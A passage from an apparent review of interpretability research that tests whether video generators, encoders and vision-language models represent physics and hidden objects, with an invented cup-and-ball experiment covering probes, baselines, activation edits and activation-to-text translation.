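The successful intervention also used a separate direction for each token position. Applying a single direction at every position either did nothing or ruined the video. The pattern that worked could represent rightward motion, or it could be a rough picture of a ball further to the right, much as edits to the Rayworld network seemed to write in an approximate next frame. Attempts to steer other quantities failed. So there is no evidence yet that the generators use gravity or launch angle, even though the probes beat the baseline most clearly on those quantities.

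### Telling possible videos from impossible ones

*The Invisible Hand of Physics*, by Parsa Esmati and colleagues, examines whether video generators represent physical plausibility. Its main tests use IntPhys and InfLevel, two collections of paired videos. In each pair, one video is physically possible and the other is not. In an impossible video, an object might vanish behind a screen or pass through something solid.

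Instead of adding random noise, Esmati and colleagues ran each generator backwards from the finished video. If v is the network's estimate of how the video should change at each moment, an ordinary run adds a small step of v at a time. The backward run subtracts it,

Z_k = Z_(k+1) − Δt · v(Z_(k+1), t_(k+1)),

where Z is the compressed video, t is the stage of the process and Δt is the size of the step. After 100 steps, the video has turned into noise from which the generator would produce almost the same video again. The researchers recorded the activations along the way and trained linear probes to label each video possible or impossible.

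Halfway through the process, the probes were right for 81.3% of videos on average in a small version of Wan, compared with 71.4% for a version of V-JEPA 2. The same kind of probe applied to the compressed video alone scored 50%, no better than guessing. The researchers conclude that the generator constructs the signal itself. On IntPhys 2, which has realistic scenes and moving cameras, all the models scored between about 55% and 68%.

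When the backward run used 20 steps instead of 100, accuracy fell from 82% to 57%, although the generator still recreated the video with only a mild loss of quality. Esmati and colleagues infer that the physical information belongs to the exact path between noise and video. This cannot be true of all physical information, because Kneifl and colleagues added noise directly, without following that path, and still read speed and gravity accurately.

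### Whether the compressed video lacks the information

The 50% result depends on how the researchers read the compressed video. They averaged it over all positions and frames, which removes most of the evidence that a disappearance is impossible. Suppose an object leaves in one video, so the brightness of one patch over four frames is 1, 1, 0, 0. In another video, the object vanishes, returns and vanishes again, so the brightness is 1, 0, 1, 0. Both averages are 0.5, and the changes from frame to frame add up to −1 in both. Counting rises and falls both as positive does distinguish the videos, because the totals are then 1 and 3.

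Ghorbani tested whether linear probes could tell possible from impossible videos, using the 360 development videos from IntPhys. Probes on Wan's compressed videos stayed near chance, even with the frame order preserved. When a fixed calculation first measured the absolute change in each region between frames, a linear probe picked the possible video in 78% of pairs. Adding the original regional values raised this to 80%. The compressed videos therefore contain information about plausibility.

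Judging one video at a time is harder, and the improved baseline reached only 62%. Wan's activations reached 81%, but that figure also covers InfLevel, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, the transformer probably does make plausibility easier to decode. It is less clear that this involves much physics, because a measure of sudden local changes does fairly well on the pairs without representing objects.

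### Where information is readable and where damage matters

Esmati and colleagues also tested which layers affect the plausibility of generated videos. They added noise to the activations of one layer at a time, let the model finish the video, and ran the result backwards so that their probes could score it. In Wan, noise reduced plausibility most around the third to fifth of the 30 layers, while plausibility was easiest to read around layer 22. In CogVideoX, the most sensitive layers were also near the beginning, and the most readable were well past the middle. In the third generator, LTX-Video, early and late layers were both sensitive, but the middle layers were the most readable.

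A probe's accuracy at a layer is therefore a poor guide to whether intervening there will have an effect. The researchers suggest that early layers establish the physical structure and later ones make it easier to read. A simpler explanation is that every later layer depends on the early ones, so adding noise to the early layers damages everything in the video, including its physics. The experiment cannot rule this out, because the noise did not target plausibility. The score also came from a probe, which might misclassify a damaged picture as an impossible event.

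### Video encoders do not seem to contain a compact physics engine

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) examined how two video encoders, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, organise physical information. About a third of the way through the layers, the accuracy of probes trained to distinguish possible from impossible videos rose sharply, from around 50% to between 85% and 95%. Probes could read the direction of a moving ball starting at the same depth, and its speed from the first layers.

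Joseph and colleagues found that the parts of the encoders' activations that encode direction overlapped with the parts that encode plausibility no more than random parts would. The overlap should be larger if the encoders worked like a physics engine, the part of a video game that computes motion, which stores a few variables such as position and velocity and uses them for every prediction. Direction was also spread over 40 to 50 dimensions. Changing one of them left the decoded direction more than 80 degrees from the target, while changing all of them brought it within half a degree. These changes show what it takes to alter a probe's reading, but not whether the encoder uses direction for anything.

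Direction and plausibility rely on some of the same computations. When the researchers suppressed attention between nearby patches and frames in the layers where both become readable, the R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14 and accuracy on plausibility fell from 78% to 62%. Recognition of objects in still pictures hardly changed.

Joseph and colleagues see this as evidence for many task-specific representations rather than a compact engine. These could still form a world model in the sense used here, which does not require compactness. The lack of overlap raises more concern about consistency, because two separate representations of the same motion could disagree. But it does not prove that they are independent, since an earlier layer could use direction to judge plausibility and store the result elsewhere.

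Conclusions about generators and encoders also depend heavily on the probe. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compared encoders with the generator LTX-Video on pairs of similar videos, one plausible and one not. With linear probes, LTX-Video came first, labelling both videos correctly in 50% of pairs. With probes that could follow changes over time, it came last with 83%, while the best encoder reached 95%. This may partly explain why Esmati and colleagues, who used linear probes, ranked generators above encoders.

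### Knowledge that fails to reach the picture, or motion statistics

Esmati and colleagues say in their subtitle that video generators "know more than they show". If so, a generator represents the correct motion but loses it while drawing the video. The steering results support part of this, because if a generator responds to a represented direction, its representation has some connection to the picture. In *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026) trained a small network to judge plausibility from a generator's activations, then used its judgements to discard bad videos early or adjust them during generation. The adjustments made videos from one version of CogVideoX substantially more consistent with physics without retraining the generator. But this may have worked because the generator was not using the information well by itself.

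The main weakness of the claim is that Kneifl et al. and Esmati et al. recorded activations while generators processed finished videos from elsewhere, not while they produced faulty ones. A network removing noise from a clip of a ball falling correctly can extract the fall from the clip, but a network generating a new video from pure noise has no correct fall to extract. Accurate probes on finished videos therefore do not show that the network represents the right motion when it generates a new one.

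Ghorbani recorded the activations of models while they generated their own output. The models, two versions of MDM and one called MotionDiffuse, turn sentences into movements of a human figure, so the physics can be calculated exactly from the positions of its joints. At every step, they produce an estimate of the finished movement. A fifth of the way through, a linear probe on MDM's activations predicted the figure's final balance better than a direct calculation from that estimate (R² of 0.84 against 0.78), as if the activations held information missing from the estimate. That advantage disappeared when Ghorbani tuned flexible probes equally carefully for both. The estimate then predicted balance better (0.89 against 0.86), and adding the activations did not improve the prediction.

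The one clear exception was how fast a jumping figure falls. At the same early stage, adding the activations raised the R² from 0.35 to 0.43. By three-fifths of the way through, the gain was below 0.02, because the estimate alone had become almost as good a predictor. The models' most common physical mistake was to leave a figure floating above the ground, and the estimate usually showed this early. When the estimate showed a floating figure a fifth of the way through, the finished figure floated about 80% of the time. These models are much smaller than video generators and produce no pictures, but they are the closest test of the claim so far, and the results give it little support.

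The opposite explanation is that the probes pick up statistics of motion that never form a usable state. This is plausible for the tests with possible and impossible videos, because a simple measure of change does well on them. Xie and Alanwar raised V-JEPA 2's score on IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3% by training it on balls in containers, but training on scenes in which nothing moved raised it to 93.8%. A better score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to keep track of objects.

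Motion statistics are a less convincing explanation of Kneifl and colleagues' results. The probes read exact values, worked on a can after training on a ball, and were most accurate at the object's location. Two of the three generators therefore seem to represent how a visible object is moving. The steering results suggest that all three use some of this information to determine which way the object rolls. However, Kneifl and colleagues acknowledge that their probes read states and do not test the laws that connect them.

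### When the object is really out of sight

Almost all these videos keep the object in view. In Kneifl and colleagues' videos, the balls never leave the frame. IntPhys hides objects behind screens, but the probes receive activations from the complete video, including the frames after the screen stops blocking the view. A network can therefore detect that an object is missing by comparing the frames before and after, without representing the object while the screen blocks the view.

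Xie and Alanwar removed this shortcut by hiding one region of the video from V-JEPA 2 after a certain point. They compared the predictor's output for that region with the encoder's representations of two versions of the scene, one with the ball still there and one where it had vanished. When the ball was moving, the output of a mid-sized V-JEPA 2 model was closer to "still there" in 92% of scenes at first, but in none about a quarter of a second later. A faint trace of the ball remained, but it was too weak to change the result. When the ball had stopped before it was hidden, the output was closer to "still there" in 41% of scenes on average. Copying the last visible view would have scored at least 97%.

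They also tested Cosmos, which generates video one piece at a time using only what came before. In the test scenes, a box closed over a ball and opened one or two seconds later. The researchers measured how strongly Cosmos predicted that the ball would be in the box, compared with scenes in which a similar ball had left the frame as the box closed. When the box stayed still, Cosmos predicted the ball more strongly in 97% of scenes after one second and 87% after two. When the box moved, the figures were 53% and 23%. Cosmos therefore seems to predict that a hidden ball will stay where it was last seen, but it does not track the ball when the box carries it away.

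## How an interpretability experiment could test a report

In an invented example, a vision-language model receives a short video of two identical metal cups standing upside down. A hand puts a red ball under one of them. The cups then either change places or slide forward and back to where they started, and the final frame doesn't show which cup hides the ball. When asked where the ball is, the model answers, "Under the left cup." An experiment on the model's activations could test whether this answer comes from a location the model has tracked. All results given for the cups are illustrative.

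### The hidden fact and its controls

By the end, the video has settled where the ball is without displaying it. Let a be +1 if the ball started on the left and −1 if it started on the right. Let m be +1 if the cups returned to their places and −1 if they changed places. The ball's final side is

s = a × m,

where +1 means left. The four kinds of video form minimal pairs, because changing either fact alone reverses the answer. A model that remembers only where the ball disappeared will be right when the cups return and wrong when they change places.

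Accidental clues can spoil the test. If the cup with the ball tilts slightly, a model can find the ball from the last frame alone, so researchers should render the videos by computer and keep everything else identical. They also need versions with glass cups, which leave the ball visible. If a model still gives wrong answers, it cannot follow the scene, and its mistakes with metal cups reveal little about how it handles hidden objects.

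Other controls rule out a vague expectation of a ball. In one, the ball rolls off the table as the cups come down, and in another, the hand takes the ball away before the cups move. Xie and Alanwar found that such controls can reverse a conclusion. When they compared a moving box that held a ball with one that never had, Cosmos seemed to retain information about the ball. Only the comparison with a ball that had left the frame showed that Cosmos was predicting a ball somewhere in the scene, not specifically in the box. They also trained V-JEPA 2's predictor on videos of hands closing over coins. It learned to predict a coin in any hand that had held one, even if the coin was gone before the hand closed.

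### From glass cups to metal cups

Neuroscientists who study mental images often train a classifier on brain activity recorded while people look at things, then apply it to activity recorded while the same people imagine them. *Multivariate cross-classification*, a review of the method, describes an experiment by Stokes and colleagues in which a classifier trained on brain activity from people seeing the letters X and O could identify which letter they were imagining.

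Researchers could do the same with the cups by training a linear probe to read s from the activations at one layer and position in the glass-cup videos, then applying it unchanged to the metal-cup videos. If the probe still reads the correct side, the model represents the hidden ball in much the same form as a visible one.

Accuracy will probably fall. In *Mental imagery can generate and regulate acquired differential fear conditioned reactivity*, classifiers using activity from V2, an early visual area, distinguished two stimuli 67.4% of the time when people viewed them and 56.6% when people imagined them. Guessing would give 50%. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, reviewed five systems that reconstruct pictures from brain activity. People matched the reconstructions to the right pictures 5.9 to 26.1 percentage points less often for imagined content than for seen content,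 and the systems ranked differently for the two kinds of content. The best layer for glass cups may therefore not be the best for metal cups. Researchers should choose the layer on one set of metal-cup videos and report the score on another.

A model may still represent a hidden ball even if a probe trained on its encoder fails on its predictor's output. The classifiers in *Decoding Images in the Mind's Eye* failed to identify what people were imagining from brain recordings, but that is little evidence that those people had no mental images. In V-JEPA 2, the encoder's probe almost never found the hidden ball in the predictor's output, but a new probe trained on that output distinguished these scenes from the controls at least 99% of the time in the main model. The output still contained information about earlier events, in a form the encoder's probe could not detect.

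A probe trained on activations at image positions may fail at word positions, especially in early layers. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-3-27B, a vision-language model from Google, and derived one direction from a picture and another from a word for each of 150 objects. The picture direction was closest to the matching word direction for only 4% of objects in layer 13, but for 67% in layer 53.

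A successful transfer can also mislead. Just before the model answers, its activations may already encode the word "left", whether the cups are glass or metal. The probe would then be detecting the next word rather than the ball's location. To prevent this, researchers can follow half of the training videos with a question about which cup is empty, so that "left" is the right answer equally often for both locations. They can also record activations at the end of the video, before the question. In a model that processes its input in order, those activations cannot depend on the question.

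### The same test for an image that never arrived

No published study seems to have trained a probe on images a model received and then applied that probe when the image was missing. *Mirage Probes* predicts whether an answer is mirage-like, not what a false image contains. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* states that it did not test the models with wrong images.

The closest experiment is a small one by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues. Gemma-3-27B wrote a fixed sentence about a picture, such as "This is a photo of a dog", while instructed either to imagine some other object or not to think about it. For 85% to 93% of objects, activations in layers 37 to 53 were closer to the direction derived from a picture of the other object when the model was told to imagine it than when it was told not to think about it. For unrelated objects, the figure ranged from 35% to 59%. A direction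 learned from seen objects can therefore respond to an imagined one. But the model was given a picture, and the prompt named the object to imagine, whereas in a mirage the model supplies the content itself and presents it as something it sees.

For a missing X-ray, researchers could first train a probe to read which lung has a shadow when an X-ray is attached. They would then send the question without an image and check whether the probe's reading predicts which lung the model then names. They would compare the probe with a classifier that receives only the wording of the question. As with the cups, the training questions would have to ask about the clear lung as often as the affected one. If the probe did better than the classifier, it would show that the model has something like a location for the shadow before it answers. Researchers would still need an intervention to show that the answer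 depends on that location.

### Baselines and unfamiliar videos

Suppose the transferred probe reads the correct side in 81% of the metal-cup videos. The input baseline should be trained on raw frames of metal-cup videos, because one trained on glass cups would rely on red pixels and fail once metal covered them. The frames in which the hand places the ball depend only on a, and the frames in which the cups move depend only on m. As with the disc colours in Othello, no weighted sum can reproduce the product of a and m, so the baseline can get at most three of the four kinds of video right, which is 75%.

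The average of 81% could therefore come from very different results. If the probe scores about 81% on each kind of video, it uses information that no weighted sum of pixels provides. If it scores 100% on three kinds and 24% on the fourth, it may be doing little more than the baseline. Researchers should report the four scores separately and also run the probe on the same network with random weights, since a wide random network can make such combinations readable by accident.

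A text-only baseline receives the question and anything the model has already written. The question is the same for every video, so the baseline scores 50% with the question alone. But if the model first writes that the ball went under the left cup and that the cups changed places, the answer follows from the text, so it is safest to record activations before the model writes anything.

With shuffled labels, the probe should score about 50%, and with 400 test videos its score will usually fall between 45% and 55%. If researchers test 60 layers and report the best one, luck alone could produce a score of about 56%, which is another reason to choose the layer using separate videos.

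Researchers should leave some combinations of object and number of swaps out of the probe's training data. They might train it on scenes with a ball and at most one swap, then test it on scenes with a coin and two or three swaps. After two swaps the coin is back on its original side, and after three it is on the other side. Researchers can also read the probe at every frame to see when the model updates the location. If the reading changes sign as the cups pass each other, the model updates the location while the object is hidden. If it changes only after the question, the model seems to work out the location on demand.

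However, a combination that is new to the probe may still be in the model's training data, since the internet has many videos of people hiding balls under cups. Researchers can leave combinations out of the data if they train their own model, but with a finished model they can only choose an unlikely scene, such as a thimble hidden under one of two flowerpots. Failure after many swaps is also ambiguous, because a model that tracks the object may have too few layers to follow a long sequence.

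### Moving the ball inside the model

The next step is an intervention. Researchers take a video that ends with the ball on the left and its partner that ends with the ball on the right, and give the first video's activations h the partner's reading:

h′ = h + ((w·h_partner − w·h) / |w|²) w.

Here w is the probe's direction, and the edit leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. The researchers then ask several questions, each in a separate copy of the conversation. The answers should be that the ball is now under the right cup, that the left cup is empty, and that one more exchange would bring the ball back to the left. The ball should still be red. An edit that only makes the word "right" more likely would produce "right" for all three location questions, which is wrong for two of them.

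Suppose the answers to these three questions change correctly in 90%, 88% and 85% of videos. If the changes were independent, all three would be correct in 0.90 × 0.88 × 0.85, or about 67%, of videos. A joint rate of 82% would suggest that the answers share a common source, but it would not prove it, because some videos may be easier to edit. A further check is to strengthen the edit gradually within one video. If all the answers depend on one represented location, they should tend to change at similar edit strengths.

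Editing a model's activations can change one answer without changing related answers to match. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave Gemma-3-27B photographs and added directions for absent objects to its activations at the image positions. The absent object then appeared in 87% of the model's captions. When they asked directly whether the object was in the photograph, "yes" answers rose only from 7% to between 12% and 19%, and random directions had a similar effect. The captions alone would have suggested that the edit changed how the model represents the scene.

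Edits can also push activations outside their normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that this is common, and proves that it must happen eventually when researchers combine coordinates from enough pairs of activations. For example, suppose each activation is two numbers, and normal activations lie within a distance of 1 from (0, 0). Both (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are normal, but taking 0.9 from each gives (0.9, 0.9), which is about 1.27 from (0, 0). The network never produces such a state by itself, so its response may reveal little about how it normally works.

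*reward-lens* (2026), a software library, checks for this with the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((h′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h′ − μ)),

where μ is the average of normal activations and Σ describes how they vary. By default, the library flags edits with a distance above 2. That threshold suits a few dimensions, but in 1,000 dimensions an ordinary activation typically lies at a distance of about 32. Comparing an edited activation with unedited ones is safer than relying on a fixed threshold.

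An edit within the normal range can still give the right answer for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes earlier work in which an edit succeeded by activating a pathway that the network does not normally use. It also cites evidence that side effects grow with the distance between the original and the replacement activations. Minimal pairs should therefore cause smaller side effects, because their activations should differ relatively little. Random edits of the same size are a further control, since they should not move the ball.

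### Whether the edit lasts

If the edit has changed the model's state of the scene, the ball should stay under the right cup as the model continues. But a transformer can attend to the original frames again and restore the old location, as happened in Rayworld. To prevent this, researchers can edit the activations at every position after the ball disappears, or make the edit and then block attention to the video. Blocking attention is a severe test because it also removes other information the model may need.

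Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RolloutFaith*, measured how long edits last in three video world models: DIAMOND, which uses diffusion; DreamerV3, which keeps a recurrent memory; and STORM, which uses a transformer. They tested each on two games, Crafter and CoinRun, and on Cartpole, a simulated pole balanced on a cart. Each model first generated four frames without interference. The researchers edited its activations during the next prediction, then let it generate eight more steps. An unedited run with the same actions and random noise served for comparison. They measured the lasting benefit as

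sustained gain = average over h = 1, …, 8 of (q_edited(h) − q_unedited(h)),

where q is the accuracy of the generated picture h steps after the edit, on a scale from 0 to 100.

Their reference edit replaced the model's activations with those computed from the real observation. In one CoinRun example with STORM, this raised accuracy on the terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0% with the edit and 61.3% without it, so most of the benefit had gone. Across the nine combinations of model and task, the average immediate gain ranged from 0.5 to 15.2 points. The sustained gain was positive in all nine, from 0.9 to 10.8 points, but in five it shrank as the researchers measured over longer periods.

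Edits that had to infer the correction did much worse. Yao and colleagues tried ten methods, some of which used probes, and the reference edit had a larger sustained gain than the best of them in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. For DIAMOND on Crafter, the best method gained 0.3 points and the reference edit gained 10.8. Some edits pushed in the wrong direction, and others pushed in a useful direction but not far enough. Of the 90 combinations of method, model and task, 68 did worse on new test episodes than on the episodes used to select the settings, and 25 went from helping to harming. An edit with a short-lived effect is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a lasting state.

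The researchers also trained one method to improve the next four predictions instead of the current one. This raised the sustained gain in five of the nine combinations. The largest increase was from 0.3 to 3.2 points, for DIAMOND on Cartpole, but the new version made DIAMOND's pictures worse on CoinRun.

To find out which parts of the model preserve an edit, the researchers restored one part to its unedited value one step after the edit and measured how much of the effect remained. The newest generated frame carried most of the effect in DIAMOND, and the recurrent memory did in DreamerV3. In STORM, both the newest state and the stored history mattered. An edit can therefore last because the model takes its own altered picture as input. In the cups example, once the model writes "right cup", that text can preserve the change for the rest of the conversation. A test of the internal state should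 have the model write about something else after the edit and mention the ball only when asked.

RolloutFaith tests whether corrections last, but not whether a model tracks a hidden object. It scored visible features such as terrain, and its reference edit replaced whole sets of activations.

### What each view predicts

| Step | Recombination | World model | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the glass-cup probe to metal cups | No better than the baselines | Better than the baselines for all four kinds of video | Better for some facts, such as the side, but not for every detail |
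| Read the probe while the cups move | Stays at the last visible side | Changes when the cups change places | Changes for familiar kinds of movement |
| Use new objects and extra exchanges | Accuracy falls as the scene becomes less familiar | Accuracy holds until the sequence is too long for the model | Accuracy holds when the parts are familiar, even if the combination is new |
| Edit the ball's side | No change, or only a push towards one word | The reported location changes | The location changes, but details filled in from training do not |
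| Ask related questions | Answers change separately | Location answers change together, and the colour stays the same | Answers change together within the tracked part of the scene |
| Continue after the edit | The old location returns unless the new text repeats the change | The new location lasts and later events update it | Tracked facts last, while other details drift |

The result in a single row is rarely enough to decide between the views. A network could represent the ball's side without using it, or use it for one answer and no longer represent it by the next. Support for the world-model view requires success in most rows for the same fact, in the same model. The combined view is compatible with mixed results, so its supporters should name in advance which details they expect the model to track.

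### Scenes with no right answer

Now suppose there is no video, and a user asks the model to imagine two cups with a ball under one of them and not to say which. Neither location is correct, so researchers can only compare the probe's reading with the model's later answer. They should save the state of the conversation before asking where the ball is, then generate the answer many times from that point. If the answer is "left" half the time, the model had not yet settled on a location, and no probe could have predicted the individual answers. If the answer is nearly always "left", the model may have settled on a location or may just have a bias toward that word. Asking which cup is empty would help distinguish these explanations.

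An instruction can also fix part of the scene. The user might ask the model to imagine a ball under the left of two cups and then swap the cups, so that the ball's location has a right answer even without a picture. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar option for brain research, in which cues determine the imagined picture by rule, but none of the studies they reviewed had used it.

Asking a model to imagine something may not put it in a special state. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested four language models with prompts to imagine seeing an object and prompts to talk about it. The wording barely changed how closely the models' activations matched those of vision models. A test on an invented scene should therefore include an ordinary request for a description as a control.

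### Turning activations into text or pictures

When researchers don't know which fact to look for, they can try to translate the activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models for this purpose. One receives an activation h and writes a description z. The other receives only z and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces

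|h − R(z)|²,

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. In Anthropic's Claude models, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

The training objective does not require the descriptions to be true. They often contained false claims about the input, and further training did not make these less frequent. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several positions in the text were more often true. For the video, "a game with cups and a hidden ball" would therefore deserve more trust than "the ball is under the left cup", the claim being tested.

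Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to edit activations. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyme, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and steered the model with the difference between the activations rebuilt from the original and edited descriptions. This worked about half the time. An experimenter could use the same method to change the ball's position from "left" to "right", then ask the same questions about the empty cup and the next exchange.

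*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raises the more basic problem that a translator may recover the input from the activation and then answer from the input. With the cups, it could recover that the ball went left and that the cups changed places, then work out the final side itself, so the tracking would take place in the translator. A fair test would compare the translator with a separate language model that receives only a reconstruction of the input.

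Some evidence suggests that translators can report information the text doesn't state. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The translations named the word at 14% to 27% of positions, although a translator might sometimes infer it from the hints. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes a training method to reduce omissions and unsupported details, which it attributes partly to language patterns the translator has already learned.

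In *The Elephant in the Question*, Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026) studied models that produce both text and images. They inserted an activation from a text into a request for a picture, and the model's image generator drew it. For a question about the continent where the largest land animal lives, the activation from the word "animal" produced a picture of an elephant, although the word "elephant" appeared in neither the question nor the answer. With words that have two meanings, such as "seal", four models drew both meanings correctly for 12.5 to 15 of 20 words, compared with about 6 to 8 when the researchers swapped the labels at random. For pairs of unnamed objects, the models succeeded in only 2 to 8 of 30 cases.

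A picture alone doesn't prove whether a model has the right concept. Braun and colleagues found that three models often answered questions about a pronoun correctly while the drawing showed the wrong object. Zhang and colleagues cite work that obtained convincing images from randomised brain data by generating many and selecting the best. Researchers can check whether the translator or generator is supplying details itself by giving it activations from a different video. If it still describes or draws a ball on the left, that detail did not come from the model under test.

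### Without access to the weights

Outside researchers can send the cup videos to a commercial model, ask the related questions in separate conversations, vary the objects and repeat each prompt many times. Consistent errors would be evidence that the model doesn't use a reliable representation of the object's location to answer. Correct and consistent answers would rule out simple shortcuts, but the model might still work out each answer from the video when asked. Researchers need access to the model's activations to test whether it represents the location before the question, or whether editing that representation changes its answers.

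An open model can serve as a substitute, but the results may not carry over. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested whether six vision-language models could name an object after the researchers added its direction to the models' activations. Only Gemma-3-27B did so more often than simple steering would explain. It named the object as a "thought" without also claiming to see it in 34.7% of trials with a blank image, but only 2.7% of trials where the image showed something else.

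Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that open models could sometimes detect an added concept without false alarms, but only after the stage of training that teaches them which responses people prefer. Before that stage, one model reported an added concept about as often when there was none as when there was one. The researchers could score these reports because they had added the concepts themselves. An outsider can't add concepts to a commercial model, so they can't score its answer this way when they ask whether it saw the ball or only inferred its location.
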